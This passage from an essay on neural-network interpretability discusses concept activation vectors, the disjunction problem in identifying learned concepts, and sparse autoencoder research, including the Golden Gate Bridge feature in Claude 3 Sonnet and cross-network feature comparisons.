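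Kim and colleagues checked the method on networks for which they could find out the right answer. They trained networks on pictures of cabs, zebras and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions to see whether a network had been relying on the object or the words. For cabs, the networks had relied on the object, and the vectors gave the same result. People who tried to work this out from heatmaps were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

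The method cannot guarantee that a direction represents the concept the researcher has in mind. Freiesleben points out that if basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction for "basketball" may be one for "orange". Räz sees this as a problem for every method that identifies a concept through examples, because any set of examples fits more than one concept. Where we see a plane, a network may respond to "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". Researchers trying to interpret a network therefore face the disjunction problem too. Räz suggests using several independent methods and checking whether they agree, and testing the methods on artificial pictures in which every part has a known label. Either approach would rule out some possible concepts but still leave more than one.

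Sparse autoencoders don't require the researcher to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to describe the activity in one layer of the first as a sum of a few features from a very long list. Training minimises

penalty = error in reconstructing the activity + λ × total strength of the features used

where λ sets how strongly the training favours short descriptions. Suppose that one unit is active for cats and for cars, and another only for cats. A cat produces the activity (3, 3) and a car produces (3, 0). Looking at the first unit alone, we can't tell a cat from a car. The autoencoder can learn one feature for the direction (1, 1) and another for (1, 0), so each picture needs only one feature. Real networks contain units like the first. Freiesleben and Räz both discuss a unit for which the images that activated it most looked like cats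 in some cases and cars in others.

The best-known result comes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that can also process images. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders on one layer of the model, and the largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also for photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

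The feature clearly passes the first test. It responds to both words and pictures, so it is unlikely to be a purely visual shortcut. It also passes the second test, but the researchers pushed it far beyond its normal range. The result is therefore better evidence of how the feature can affect the model's answers than of how it usually does.

In similar later work on vision, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* that autoencoder features were much more specific to one idea than CLIP's original units. Changing these features in the part of a model that processes pictures also changed what an attached language model wrote. A cat feature of this kind could affect any answer about the picture. That is closer to what Camp requires than anything in a two-label classifier, where a feature can only affect the choice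 between "cat" and "dog".

### Do different networks learn the same features?

Chris Olah and colleagues have suggested that networks trained for similar tasks all have to develop much the same features. If so, that would be some evidence that the features belong to the things in the pictures rather than to the peculiarities of one network. Freiesleben is doubtful, because he suspects that the useful concepts people don't use far outnumber the ones they do, in which case two networks could succeed with quite different sets.

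He does accept that networks learn features of some general value, because engineers regularly adapt a network trained for one task to another using few new pictures. This would not work if everything the network had learned applied only to its original training pictures. But the original network could be useful for a new task without having the features that a third network would develop.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) compared networks more directly in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a single autoencoder simultaneously on several vision networks that differed in design and training, so that features found in one network's activity had to help reconstruct the activity of the others. The shared features ranged from colours and textures to parts of objects and whole objects.

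The method rewards the autoencoder for finding features that the networks share, so it is not a neutral measure of how much they have in common. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) also reports that training ordinary sparse autoencoders on similar data can produce very different lists of features for the same network. A difference between two networks' lists may therefore come from the autoencoders. Fel and colleagues made the lists more stable by requiring each feature to stay close to combinations of real data, but a stable list may still divide the network's activity in a way that the network doesn't use.

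Even perfect agreement between networks would not solve the disjunction problem, because networks that learn from similar photographs could all develop a feature for cats on sofas. A researcher would need to test the shared feature as strictly as a classifier's answers and, in a model with language, check that it is also active for the word "cat". Switching it off should make each network worse at recognising cats but not sofas.
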